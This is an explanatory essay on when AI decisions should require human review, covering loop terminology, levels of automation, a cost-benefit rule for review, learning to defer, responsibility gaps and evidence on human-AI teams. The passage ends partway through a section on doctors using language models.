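# When AI decisions should require a human: surgery, medical screening, low-risk automation and driverless taxis

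## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A system has a *human in the loop* when its decisions cannot take effect until a person has made or approved them. For example, a surgical robot might plan each cut and show the plan on a screen, then stay still until the surgeon presses a pedal. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A bank's software might send out customers' payments while an employee follows them on a screen and can stop any that look wrong. If the employee does nothing, the payments go through. Humans are *out of the loop* when no person approves or watches the individual decisions. An email provider's spam filter works this way, although engineers may check a sample of its results and users can retrieve misfiled emails from the junk folder.

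Whether a person takes part in a decision depends partly on engineering and partly on rules. A law, a licence condition or a hospital's own policy may require a person to take part even where the machine could make the decision alone. Such a rule is a *human requirement*. People usually defend it as a safeguard, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that its defenders seldom specify what the person is supposed to do.

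*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that use it differently. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, that person authorises grave actions. In machine learning, the phrase can describe someone who labels examples to train a model and who may never approve a decision about anyone.

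Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. They find one of its earliest appearances in an engineering diagram of a remotely controlled machine, where a person can be part of an actual circuit: information runs from the sensors to a controller, and instructions run back to the motors. A decision about a loan or a job application has no such return path, and being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means that the colleague tells you things. In their view, this vagueness suits sellers, who can mention a human in the loop and let buyers assume the system is safe. That is a fair complaint about advertising, but engineers and regulators now use the phrase widely, so it is probably more practical to define it precisely than to abandon it.

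### A necessary link or a corrector

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the clearest attempt to define "in the loop" and "on the loop", using cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the system would produce no decision without them. The paper likens this person, such as the surgeon with the pedal, to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system would produce its decision without them but they could have blocked or changed it. This person, such as the bank employee, is a corrector, like a switch beside the track.

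The test gives definite answers in cases that the loop image leaves unclear. A person whose signature is required is a link even if she signs mechanically, because the decision can't take effect until she does. When someone monitoring payments lets a good one through, she makes no difference to that payment, but her monitoring still has value because she would have stopped a bad one.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which of a system's decisions one asks about. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Nobody can correct the emergency braking as it happens, though someone may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand.

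Baum and Laux define "on the loop" more broadly than most people do. They include the auditor who reads last week's logs and the manager who sets limits in advance, as long as either can keep adjusting the system while it runs. Those people matter, but neither can stop a payment that is already going out. In the narrower and more common usage, a system with only auditors and rule-setters has humans out of the loop, and the spam filter is one such system.

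A person at the gate can have very little control. Suppose the bank changes its system so that an employee must sign every payment, and 960 arrive in an eight-hour day. She has thirty seconds for each, and within a week she is likely to be clicking "approve" on nearly everything. This is *nominal review*, in which a person signs off without the time, information or authority to change the result. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) roughly assumes that the gate is the stricter arrangement, and assigns a human in the loop to high and medium risks and a human on the loop to low ones. Baum and Laux seem right to disagree with that assumption.

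An employee who signs off on each payment is also limited to approving or refusing the one on her screen. An employee who monitors all the payments might notice forty small transfers to one new account within an hour, each unremarkable on its own, and suspend the software until someone finds out why.

Evidence from software development suggests that human approval can be a weak safeguard. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, the user is asked to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about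 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier given the same commands blocked 89%.

The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so requiring human approval in addition to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

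The study has limits. The testers had no project of their own at risk and knew that someone was evaluating them, and Anthropic sells the product. The study compared people with an automated check, so it is evidence against relying on a human's sign-off, but it does not show that a human monitor would have done well. Nor does it show that users never look at what they approve. In Anthropic's own data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Perhaps people think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones, although plans may simply give them more to disagree with. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

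Most of a monitor's job is detecting rare, unexpected events, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) put first in its list of things that skilled controllers do badly. Payments that need a signature wait when the signer is out ill, whereas monitored payments go out unchecked when the monitor is absent. A monitor gives more control than a signature only if she has alarms that show her where to look, enough time to stop a decision before it takes effect, and permission to do so.

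### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles, and a ten-level scale of automation grew from that work. In the version that the National Research Council printed, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports to the person afterward, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

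Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the others, because the person stops being a link and becomes a corrector. If the bank employee falls asleep at her desk, the payment never leaves at level 5, but at level 6 it leaves when the timer runs out. The change reverses what happens when nobody is paying attention, even though a designer could describe it as one more step of automation.

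A single scale also doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each of these four stages can have its own level of automation.

For example, a customer who mostly pays rent and grocery bills orders a €9,000 transfer to a foreign account she has never used.

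- **Gathering.** The software collects the amount, the recipient, the device she is using, her location and her payments over the past year.
- **Analysing.** It turns these into a fraud score of, say, 0.82 out of 1.
- **Choosing.** Someone or something must now decide whether to release the payment, hold it or refuse it.
- **Acting.** The money moves, or the bank freezes it and contacts the customer.

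A bank might automate everything except the choice of whether to hold a payment. An employee reads the score and clicks to make that choice, so she is in the loop, and the computer does the rest. A second bank might let the software choose as well and give the employee ten minutes to object. She is then on the loop, though her screen is almost identical. At a third bank, the software decides to hold the payment and the employee telephones the customer. The bank may well count her as a human in the loop, but she took no part in the choice.

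The early stages also limit what a person at the third stage can do. If the software passes on only payments that score above 0.7, a fraudulent payment that scores 0.4 never reaches the employee, so she is in the loop only for the payments it flags. Even then, she starts from the machine's score, which leaves her open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

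Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the levels. The National Research Council used them to recommend less automation of decisions where uncertainty and risk are higher. Passing an aircraft from one controller to another could be highly automated because the results are predictable, but instructions to pilots call for less automation because a pilot may misunderstand them or be unable to comply. Jamieson and Skraaning later accepted that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are safer to use for describing systems than for designing them. Surgical robots and cars now have their own scales.

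### Presence, power and accountability

Much of the argument about humans in the loop fails to distinguish between whether a person is present, whether that person can change the result, and whether that person is accountable for it.

Presence is the easiest to establish because a staff rota or a log of clicks is enough, which also makes it the easiest to fake. Power is harder to establish. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably. First, some available action must be able to avert the harm. Second, the overseer must be able to carry it out. Third, she must know that the danger is near and which action would help. Fourth, she must want to prevent the harm. The employee with 960 payments meets the first condition because she has a "reject" button. With thirty seconds for each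 payment and only a score to go on, she probably fails the third. If her manager grades her on payments cleared per hour, she may come to fail the fourth too.

The person nearest the case may not hold the most power, either. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the reviewer who corrects single outputs in real time from the developers who watch for a decline across thousands of cases and retrain the system, and from the compliance officers who can order them to retrain it. Counting the humans in the loop would not distinguish a hospital with a weak reviewer and strong developers from one with the reverse.

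Accountability is distinct from both. A bank can owe a customer her money back whether or not any employee saw the payment, so an organization can remain accountable even when no person takes part in individual decisions. It is worse when someone is present and takes the blame but has no power to change anything. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the established term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car built to absorb impact, and apply it to clinicians who become scapegoats for failures inside an opaque system.

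Overseers seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This result is about how people felt, so it cannot settle who deserved the blame, but it suggests that naming someone as responsible for a decision is a poor way to make them feel responsible for it.

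This has become pressing because the usual arrangement is shifting. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence grows. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that, even before Anthropic made its automated check the default, new users of Claude Code let every action through in about a fifth of their sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom still. But one of the interviewed practitioners, who works on defence surveillance, stressed that national law ruled out a human on the loop, whatever the technology could do, because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

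A rule requiring human involvement can keep a person in the decision after engineers would have removed them. Sometimes that will be wise, and sometimes it will produce delay and nominal review. Judging when such a rule is better than letting the system act, or than monitoring it and letting people appeal afterwards, requires comparing how each arrangement would work in practice, including how tired the people who sign off on decisions and the people who monitor the system would be.

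## Criteria for requiring a human

Some reasons for requiring a human are about results, since a person might prevent mistakes. Whether one does depends on the decision, the system and the reviewer. Other reasons would apply even if the results stayed the same, for instance that someone must answer for harm, or that the state owes people a human decision.

### When review improves results

Severity is the most familiar criterion. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid, separates mistakes that waste an aid worker's trip from mistakes that deprive a person of aid. The system may rank households and queue them for a person to review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". But if the money runs out after 500 households, the family in place 501 gets nothing, even though the software never rejected it and perhaps nobody reviewed its case. A rule based on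 severity therefore has to cover every output that can cause serious harm, including a low place in a queue.

If people can undo a mistake quickly and easily, it may be better to let the system act and correct its mistakes afterwards. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, give the example of a chatbot that helps customers find forms. A customer who lands on the wrong page can simply go to the right one, and having a human check every answer would cancel the benefit of the chatbot. They think approving a reimbursement may warrant a human. Bail is harder, because a judge can release a wrongly detained defendant the next morning but can't give back the night in jail or the job he lost by missing a shift. If the judge mistakenly releases someone dangerous who then commits a crime, nobody can undo the crime. Both errors are partly irreversible,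 so reversibility alone doesn't show which one to guard against.

The system's error rate matters because a reviewer can only correct mistakes that the system makes, but an overall rate can mislead when some kinds of result are wrong much more often than others. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses a program that looked for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its makers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Suppose such a program tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer, and that it misses almost none of them but raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in ten. Its overall error rate is 9%, but nearly half of its 190 positive results are wrong, compared with almost none of its 810 negative results. A pathologist would therefore find far more mistakes to correct by reviewing the positives than by reviewing the negatives.

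A reviewer also has to catch errors without adding new ones, and her override rate doesn't show whether she does. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and she overrules 2% of its outputs, she may be overruling correct ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults among the cases to see how many she finds, and asking her to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Experts can also defer too readily to the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Probation officers often have information about an offender that a risk-scoring tool lacks, yet Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites studies in which their overrides made the predictions less accurate.

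Reviewers also need enough time. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft its rulings on unemployment claims from the hearing transcript and the evidence. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign the ruling if she agreed. The plan aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Nobody can read a long transcript in five minutes, so a referee who didn't already know the case could check little more than whether the ruling sounded reasonable. Her review would be nominal, even though she could revise the document. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that if a competent reviewer needs longer than the decision allows, the system should act within limits that people have set in advance, without waiting for approval.

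But taking three hours over each claim delays the others. A referee who does so decides about 13 claims in a 40-hour week, and at five minutes each she could decide 480. People with valid claims still have to pay rent while they wait. The harm from delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In one of Matthias's examples, radio signals take 20 minutes to reach a vehicle on Mars, so asking Earth to approve a move would take at least 40 minutes, but the vehicle can usually stand still safely while it waits. Delay is far more dangerous when two aircraft are on a collision course. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour human review for risky decisions, accept that it can slow decisions in a medical emergency.

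### A decision rule

These criteria fit into one comparison. On average, having a person review a system's outputs is worthwhile when

p·d·C − (1−p)·f·K > r

- *p* is the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *C* is the cost of an error that nobody catches. It reflects both severity and reversibility, because it counts the harm that remains after any later correction.
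- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
- *K* is the cost of wrongly overturning a correct output.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing one output, including the cost of delay.

The first product is the average harm the reviewer prevents per output, and the second is the average harm she causes. The time available affects *d* and *f*, since a hurried reviewer is likely to catch fewer errors and make more of her own.

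Suppose a bank's software approves business loans. Each bad loan costs the bank $100,000, and refusing a good customer costs it $20,000 in lost profit. A reviewer catches half the bad loans, wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones and costs $50 per loan.

| Share of loans that are bad | Loss she prevents per loan | Loss she causes per loan | Gain before her cost | Gain after her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
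| 2% | $1,000 | $196 | $804 | $754 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $199 | $51 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $200 | −$150 | −$200 |

If the software's error rate is 2%, the bank should clearly employ her. If a better version lowers the rate to 0.1%, she loses the bank about $150 per loan even if she works for nothing, because she has fewer bad loans to catch and slightly more good ones to refuse by mistake, though she is as good at her job as before. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.5%.

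Now suppose that both kinds of mistake cost $1, as they might when software labels holiday photos. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer prevents 1 cent of harm per photo and causes 0.98 cents, for a net gain of 0.02 cents. At 0.1%, she causes about a cent more harm per photo than she prevents. A $50 review would lose money at any error rate, because she would save only 50 cents per photo even if every label were wrong.

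High stakes alone don't justify human review, though low stakes do make an expensive review pointless. If a bad loan cost $10 million and a lost customer $2 million, both a hundred times as much as before, the reviewer at an error rate of 0.1% would lose the bank about $15,000 per loan, because the higher stakes apply to her mistakes as well as the software's. High stakes favour review when the software's errors do much more harm than the reviewer's. If a lost customer still cost $20,000, review at 0.1% would pay once a bad loan cost more than about $500,000.

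Leaving out the cost of the review itself, the rule rearranges to

p/(1−p) > (f/d) × (K/C)

The left side is the odds that an output is wrong. The right side combines *f/d*, which describes the reviewer, and *K/C*, which describes the stakes. In the loan example the right side is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so review does more good than harm when the error rate is above about 0.4%. If the reviewer caught only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, that threshold would rise to nearly 4%, and her review would do more harm than good at an error rate of 2%.

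The rule leaves out several things, including correlation between errors. The software and the reviewer might both accept the same forged accounts, so she would catch fewer real errors than a test with planted faults would suggest. Many errors can also occur at once. A faulty update might cause the software to approve a thousand bad loans in one night and ruin the bank, which is worse than a thousand losses spread over ten years. A monitor with the power to suspend the software might prevent that, but a calculation that treats each output separately doesn't include this benefit.

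When a catastrophic error is rare, nobody is likely to have enough experience of the system to know how often it occurs, and that rate can determine whether review is worth having. For example, an error might cost $100 billion, while wrongly overturning an output still costs $20,000. If the error occurs once in a million outputs, review prevents $50,000 of expected harm per output and is well worth having. If it occurs once in a billion, review prevents only $50 and isn't worth having. The calculation also treats a certain loss of $100,000 as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion, but a society might reasonably pay more to avoid the catastrophe.

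Even ordinary error rates take time to measure. If testers check 600 outputs at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the break-even point for the loans. Until someone has done that work, human review has the extra benefit of showing how often the system is wrong. This is a good reason to require a human while a system is new, and also a reason to give the requirement an end date, or at least to reconsider it once the error rate has been measured.

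Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their method requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, how often failures occur, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The loan reviewer is a failure detector too, with bad loans as the failures. But Sheridan and Parasuraman compare a human detector with an automated one, while the rule above compares having a reviewer with having none.

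Human review is worth comparing with both an automated checker and no check at all. Suppose an automated checker would catch 80% of the bad loans but wrongly stop 4% of the good ones. If 5% of loans are bad, mistakes cost the bank an average of $1,760 per loan with the checker and $2,690 with the human reviewer. If 0.1% are bad, they cost $819 with the checker, $250 with the reviewer and $100 with neither. A legislator who requires human review makes this choice in advance, whatever the system's error rate is or becomes.

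### Reviewing only some cases

The bank can use *selective review*, which means sending only some loans to a person, usually those where the system is unsure or the stakes are high.

The classic version is the reject option, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule expresses the harm of declining to answer as a fraction of the harm of a wrong answer. The system gives its most probable answer only if the chance of that answer being wrong is lower than this fraction. If declining is a twentieth as harmful as a mistake, the system declines whenever it is less than 95% sure.

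A reviewer can be worth paying for if they check only doubtful cases, even when checking every case would lose money. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans with an average error rate of about 0.1%. Having a reviewer check them all loses the bank about $2 million. But if software marks 100 loans as doubtful and 5% of those are bad, checking only those 100 gains about $2,260 per loan, or $226,000 in total. The reviewer may also do better work, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. It also suggests calling in a person when a pattern across many actions looks unusual, such as steadily mounting costs.

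Chow's rule depends only on how unsure the system is, but a case that is hard for the system may be just as hard for a person. Methods for *learning to defer* compare how well the system and the person are likely to do. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the training of a predictor together with a function that decides when to hand a case over, and Madras and colleagues with incorporating human experts' decisions. In the simplest form, the system hands over a case when the expert is less likely to get it wrong. If a system has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and a radiologist has a 65% chance, the system should keep the scan, even though it is very unsure. If another scan shows a rare condition that the system would identify 90% of the time and a specialist 97% of the time, the system should hand it to the specialist.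 Learning to defer is closely related to Chow's rule, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one deferral rule is equivalent to it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the comparison to experts whose reliability varies over time. For example, if a system is right 92% of the time on some kind of case, and a reviewer is right 96% of the time in the morning but 88% by late afternoon, the reviewer should handle those cases in the morning and the system should handle them in the late afternoon.

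Selective review depends on the system's confidence being accurate. If the software gives a fraudulent loan application a 99.9% chance of being legitimate, the loan goes through without human review. The bank can have someone check a random sample of high-confidence decisions, which won't stop most of the errors but will show roughly how common they are.

The people affected could also choose the cases by appealing. Huq considers a version in which only those who narrowly missed a threshold could appeal to a human, and doubts that it would help. He expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of their case, and he expects reviewers to have trouble telling honest appeals from dishonest ones. If reviewers reverse a correct refusal of a benefit, the money may come from someone who needed it more. These worries are plausible, but whether they hold depends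 on the sizes of *d*, *f* and *K*, so they could be true of some appeals systems and false of others.

### What people want to delegate

The decision rule doesn't include people's preferences about what machines should do. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that might explain people's willingness to delegate a task to AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the machine. They collected about 1,000 responses from American online workers, who each rated one of 100 tasks and chose among four arrangements, from a person working alone to full automation. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. They mostly wanted a person to lead and the AI to help.

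Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. The three measures of risk (accountability, uncertainty and the impact of failure) did not correlate significantly with willingness to delegate once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. Severity alone was therefore a poor guide to people's preferences, as it is to the value of review. Lubars and Tan recorded these preferences before chatbots were widely used and expected them to change.

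The decision rule has no equivalent of motivation. Respondents were less willing to delegate reading bedtime stories to their child than scheduling an important business meeting, although they rated the meeting as riskier. Only five people rated each task, but the result makes sense because some human involvement, such as a parent reading to a child, is valuable in itself. Whether this value, or the public's consent more generally, could justify a law is a separate question from whether a reviewer catches errors.

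### Someone to answer for harm

A common argument for requiring a human is that otherwise nobody will be responsible when something goes wrong. Matthias gave the best-known account of this *responsibility gap*:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for how she uses it, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
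3. Neither of them can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while it is in use.
4. Such a machine will therefore cause some harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the system may have been working properly, since it learns by trying things out. Matthias thought society would not give up machines like this and would have to find a new way to deal with the gap.

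In a footnote about the lung cancer program, Matthias rejects the idea of filling the responsibility gap by requiring a human to approve decisions and answer for them. The program's makers intended it for places with no senior pathologist, and he argues that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or acts too fast for her, as when software controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

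His first premise is another problem for the proposal. By that standard, it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for the results only if she has real control over them. The bank employee with thirty seconds for each payment lacks that control, so her signature does not close the responsibility gap.

*AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with many people responsible for the same harm. For the lift system, they would include whoever designed it, sold it, and decided to install it in a busy tower. The third premise may also be weaker than it was in 2004, since many of today's systems stop learning before release and their makers can test the version that people will use, though not in every situation it will encounter.

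Those who argue that AI creates a responsibility gap can reply that having many responsible people may be little better than having none. Each can blame the others, and the injured person may never find one who will answer for the harm. A law can deal with this problem by naming a company or a senior manager in advance. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take on responsibility simply by declaring that they do. None of these solutions requires a person to take part in each decision, so the need for someone to answer is a strong argument for clear liability rules but a fairly weak one for human review.

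### The right to a human decision

Another argument is that people have a right to a human decision when a great deal depends on it. *AllotNet*, for example, reserves the final decision on aid for a human whom people can ask for an explanation. Shany (2023) assesses the case for such a right by examining how advocates have justified new human rights in the past, which they did by appealing to moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

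Huq takes a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as the hardest case for his own scepticism. A woman in Arkansas named Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The argument from her case runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the state refuses someone an important benefit, it should hear her reasons against the refusal.
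2. An automated system considers only the kinds of facts that its designers chose beforehand.
3. Some applicants will therefore have a decisive reason that the system misses.
4. A human could hear that reason, so the state owes these applicants a human decision.

Huq shares the concern about cases like Taylor's but rejects the conclusion. He thinks a mistaken decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, and that it matters more whether the system that made it was flawed. He argues that any count of errors must include those that human reviewers would add. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. This supports him only partly, because a difference between two sentences doesn't show which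 was wrong. He adds that hearing new reasons can't help when the law makes only a few fixed facts relevant. Even where a reviewer would have helped Taylor, correcting the system's data or design could protect many later applicants like her.

Huq also does not accept that human decisions are always more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to explain her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer a machine. Huq suggests replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that has sound training data and meets the industry's standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports his view and describes the goal as better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

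Technology has weakened the second premise since Huq wrote, because a system is no longer necessarily limited to a list of facts. Nevada, for example, planned a tool that would base its recommendations on transcripts of hearings, where a claimant can say anything she likes. Such a tool may still give her explanation too little weight, as a tired official may, but that is a matter of its error rate.

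Solove and Matsumi reply to arguments of this kind in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their point is strongest when there is no correct answer to compare a decision with. A parole board may have to judge whether a prisoner's remorse is sincere and how much it should count. Researchers can check later whether he committed another crime, but they can't check whether he deserved a second chance, so the system has no error rate for that part of the decision and the decision rule can't be applied. Huq himself thought in 2020 that machines were unsuitable for decisions with a moral element.

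People could settle the moral questions publicly in advance and let the system apply the result. That would probably work for a benefit that depends on income and family size, but it works less well for parole, where the unusual features of a case are often the reason for having a hearing. A right to a human decision is therefore much easier to defend for moral judgements than for checking whether someone qualifies under fixed rules.

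### Meaningful human control

People who want to restrict autonomous weapons often demand *meaningful human control* over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what such control would require, both in weapons and in other autonomous systems. They begin with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if her way of deciding on it responds to reasons and is her own. A man who sees that he should help someone in the street, but is stopped by his fear of open spaces, fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second.

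Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then argue that a machine can be part of the process by which a person decides and acts. When it is, the person controls what happens through the machine only if the whole process meets similar conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed to do this. It did well in tests only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow even when its answers were right.

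*Tracing* means that at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has meaningful control, even if everyone has good intentions.

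On this account, being in the loop isn't enough for control, and control doesn't have to be exercised close to the event. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them because there are only seconds to act. A pilot exercises much of her control earlier, by checking that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do, and she relies on engineers and inspectors to have done their part. If one of them was careless, that person may be responsible. The EU's AI Act seems to treat presence similarly. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it requires that a human be able to override a high-risk system, but not that one be present.

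The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians because he doesn't care about the difference. The weapon does what he wants, and he understands both the weapon and his responsibility, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it is under meaningful human control. Meaningful human control therefore can't be enough to make a system acceptable. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the account in practice.

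Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control is necessary for a good system but doesn't guarantee one. In the commander's case, it at least makes clear who committed the crime. They also think the relevant reasons depend on the setting. An automated car has to respond to the rules of the road but not to the laws of war. Once a regulator has named the reasons that matter, it can test for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes as it should, as one could by showing the wolf detector a husky in the snow. An inspector could test for tracing by asking the person who claims responsibility for a system to predict what it will do in twenty unusual cases. If she gets most of them wrong, she doesn't understand the system well enough to control it, even if she signs every decision.

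## Whether human reviewers improve decisions

People often defend requiring a human by assuming that a person and an AI together will make better decisions than the AI alone. To test this, researchers have to score people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI on the same task. Many studies leave out the AI alone, so they can show that doctors do better with AI but not that adding a doctor improves on the AI's own decisions.

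### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had scored humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

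On average, people using AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

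| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In every hundred bird photographs, the AI made 27 errors, and the participants must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90% accuracy. In every hundred hotel reviews, they replaced at least four of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little chance of telling when the AI is wrong about it.

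In more than 95% of these systems the person made the final decision, so the results apply directly to humans in the loop and much less to people who monitor AI. The results are also dated, since most of the AI was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. Again, people using AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

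The shortfall looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had scored the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The update is fairly good evidence that the old pattern still holds with newer technology, but weak evidence that human involvement has become more harmful. If the pattern does hold, a requirement to involve a human can stop being useful as systems improve, as happened in the loan example.

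### Doctors using language models

The best-known medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning and final diagnoses without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, yet GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

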